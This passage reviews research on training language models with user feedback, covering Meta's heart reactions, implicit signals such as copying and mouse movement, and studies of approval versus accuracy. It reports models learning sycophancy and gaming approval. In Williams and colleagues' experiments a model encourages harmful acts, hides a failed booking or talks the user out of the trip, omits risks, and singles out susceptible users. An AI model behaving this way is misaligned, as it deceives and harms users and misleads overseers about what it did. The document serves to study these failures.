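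The rise in goodbyes shows how a model can pick up a habit from a property of its prompts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably because satisfied users were already leaving. During the later training, the system sampled four answers to each prompt and favoured the one with the highest scores, so higher scores for farewell prompts in general could not directly affect the choice. But the Love model had learned to associate the word itself with hearts, and it scored answers containing that word higher whatever the prompt. When a user had just said hello, it could give a higher score to an answer that wished them a wonderful day and ended the conversation. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

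Goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, raising the share of answers that contain it from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain more likely came from a general change in tone. Han and colleagues found that the answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

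A better choice of prompts would not have fixed the Love model's other weaknesses. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely reward a model for refusing them. Filtering out unsafe examples barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalty.

### Learning from silence and mouse movements

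Because so few users rate answers, some researchers use *implicit signals*, which are actions users take anyway, such as copying an answer or scrolling through it. These give far more data than ratings do, but the lack of a signal is hard to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it.

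They treat copying as the product of two hidden events. A user copies an answer only if they like it (Y\* = 1) and are in a situation where they would act on that (T = 1), so

$$Y=Y^*\,T .$$

If p is the chance that the user likes an answer and t is the chance that they would act, an answer that nobody copied still has some chance of being good:

$$P(Y^*=1\mid Y=0)=\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

Suppose users like 70% of answers to both factual questions and casual remarks. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like, 5% of the casual answers they like, and none of the answers they dislike. Overall, they copy 56% of factual answers and 3.5% of casual ones. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure would conclude that the model is far worse at casual conversation, although users like both kinds of answer equally. Users liked 32% of the uncopied factual answers and 69% of the uncopied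 casual ones.

Wang and colleagues train one network to estimate p and another to estimate t, and use both to work out how likely each uncopied answer is to be good. They prove that this gives an unbiased reward model if the estimates are right. The estimates are hard to get right because copying data alone can't distinguish p = 0.7 and t = 0.8 from p = 0.8 and t = 0.7, which both give a copying rate of 56%. They report good results, but they tested the method on copying simulated from existing ratings, so the tests don't show how well it would separate liking from habit in a real product.

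Chang and colleagues looked at signals that don't require the user to act on an answer. They paid crowdworkers to ask language models about topics of their choice, recorded the workers' mouse movements, and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. They tried to predict which answer each worker preferred in 695 pairs shown side by side, then used the predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results out of 10. The last column of the table gives the average improvement over SFT, with a standard error of about 0.05.

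| Source of preferences | Accuracy of predictions | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, with basic text features | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, with basic text features | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze, with basic text features | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | not applicable | 0.11 |

People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred, and with long answers they moved the mouse along with their eyes because they had to scroll. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, since the team selected the 50 most useful measurements using the same data they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7% with mouse and gaze data combined.

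The training results are harder to interpret. The best predictor didn't produce the best model, and the workers' stated preferences produced the smallest gain, even though they are what the other methods try to predict. Chang and colleagues suggest that the stated preferences did badly because they came without a measure of confidence, which the DPO variant used for the predicted ones. So the table isn't evidence that inferring preferences from mouse movements is better than asking for them.

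In another part of the study, workers saw one answer at a time and said whether they preferred it to the answer to their previous question. The workers were making cross-prompt comparisons themselves, though both questions were on the same topic. The team predicted 62.9% of these choices correctly with mouse and gaze data and 52.4% from the text, but they had only 248 examples.

### When users approve of worse answers

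Using mouse movements and careful weighting can at best recover what users liked. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people like the more accurate assistant, with a design that rules out differences in raters and topics. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

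The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time when a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. The researchers then randomly assigned about 400 people to the four versions. Half discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and the rest got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

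Participants penalised a model for disagreeing with them, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the uninstructed one. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when training continues on approval of this kind. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO. Language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the team kept a small share of the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, trained on them and collected new conversations with the updated model. They did this in four settings:

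| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by drugs, theft or violence seeks support | Supporting the user's wish | To encourage harmful behaviour |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
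| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had safety training and rarely behaved this way in most settings, but the harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds when all the simulated users' ratings rewarded them. In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of such users to 2%, while the rest rewarded responsible advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from the descriptions in their prompts and encouraged only those users.

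Training on the extremes may have given the minority's ratings more weight. In most runs, the team kept only the top and bottom sixteenth of conversations. If they ranked all users together, a 2% minority could supply up to 32% of the approved examples. A small group could be similarly overrepresented in a product if only the most enthusiastic users click to rate answers.

Correcting for prompt mismatch would not remove this behaviour. A baseline for each prompt compares an answer with what the same user would normally approve of, and a susceptible user still rates the harmful answer above average.

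The team first tried mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. The team also tried having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about its success and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not replace inspecting the conversations, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original.

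These results all come from invented users. The team's descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible, although the team reports that the effect remained without such hints. It also calls the risky-advice setting unrealistic. Real users might give such ratings less consistently, and a company might notice the behaviour sooner. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a few bad raters, but not how many such raters there are.

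Sharma and colleagues searched real users' conversations with Claude for ones that might distort someone's view of reality, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. Some of that difference may come from the prompts. These cases were most common in areas such as relationships, and at Meta hearts also clustered in emotional conversations, so people may give approval more readily on such topics. Comparing thumbs-up rates within each topic would give more convincing evidence.

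### Flattery in same-prompt pairs

Developers can avoid the effects of easy prompts by showing people two answers to the same prompt, because the prompt-specific constant cancels. People can still prefer flattery, which doesn't cancel because it is a difference between the answers. If a user calls a parking fine outrageous and sees one answer that agrees and another that explains why the fine is valid, the user may choose the first only because it agrees.

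Naveed and Fain cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) as evidence that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred answers with more potential to undermine the user's judgement.

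Paid annotators give some protection against the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed. A model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many annotators share. But this protection disappears when annotators write their own prompts and judge the replies, as they did for some of Anthropic's preference data.

It is still uncertain how much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training, since its pretraining text also contains plenty of agreement and flattery. OpenAI said that its main reward signal restrained sycophancy, so adding user ratings can increase sycophancy even if the existing data already contains some of the same bias.

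### What user ratings are good for

Han and colleagues turned to user reactions because paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers write, while real users have their own goals. User ratings also cover the questions people ask in practice, including subjects that nobody thought to give to annotators. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean that something has gone wrong. Its A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not reveal the sycophancy, but feedback from the full release helped lead the company to reverse the update within days.

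Ratings can be more trustworthy for comparing whole models than for training them. Han and colleagues scored answers from ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. The average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They also found that new users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This suggests that the clicks reflect more than passing moods, but it doesn't prove that they reflect good answers, because people who already enjoy a chatbot may both click more and stay longer.

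Another Meta team gave user reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict several user signals, including thumbs-up clicks and whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes. The signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering, so the team used only those two, and only to help select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared two answers to the same prompt, which often came from a real user's conversation.

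Seven of the eight versions the team released after the launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users used them. The other version was overfitted to the reward model, and how much active users used it fell by 2.9%. The reward model scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of internal prompts. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

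This arrangement takes prompts from real use and judgements from same-prompt pairs, so a style can't look good just because it was used on easy prompts. But the annotators chose the more engaging answer, and the live tests measured how much people chatted, so neither would show whether a character keeps people talking by agreeing with everything they say.
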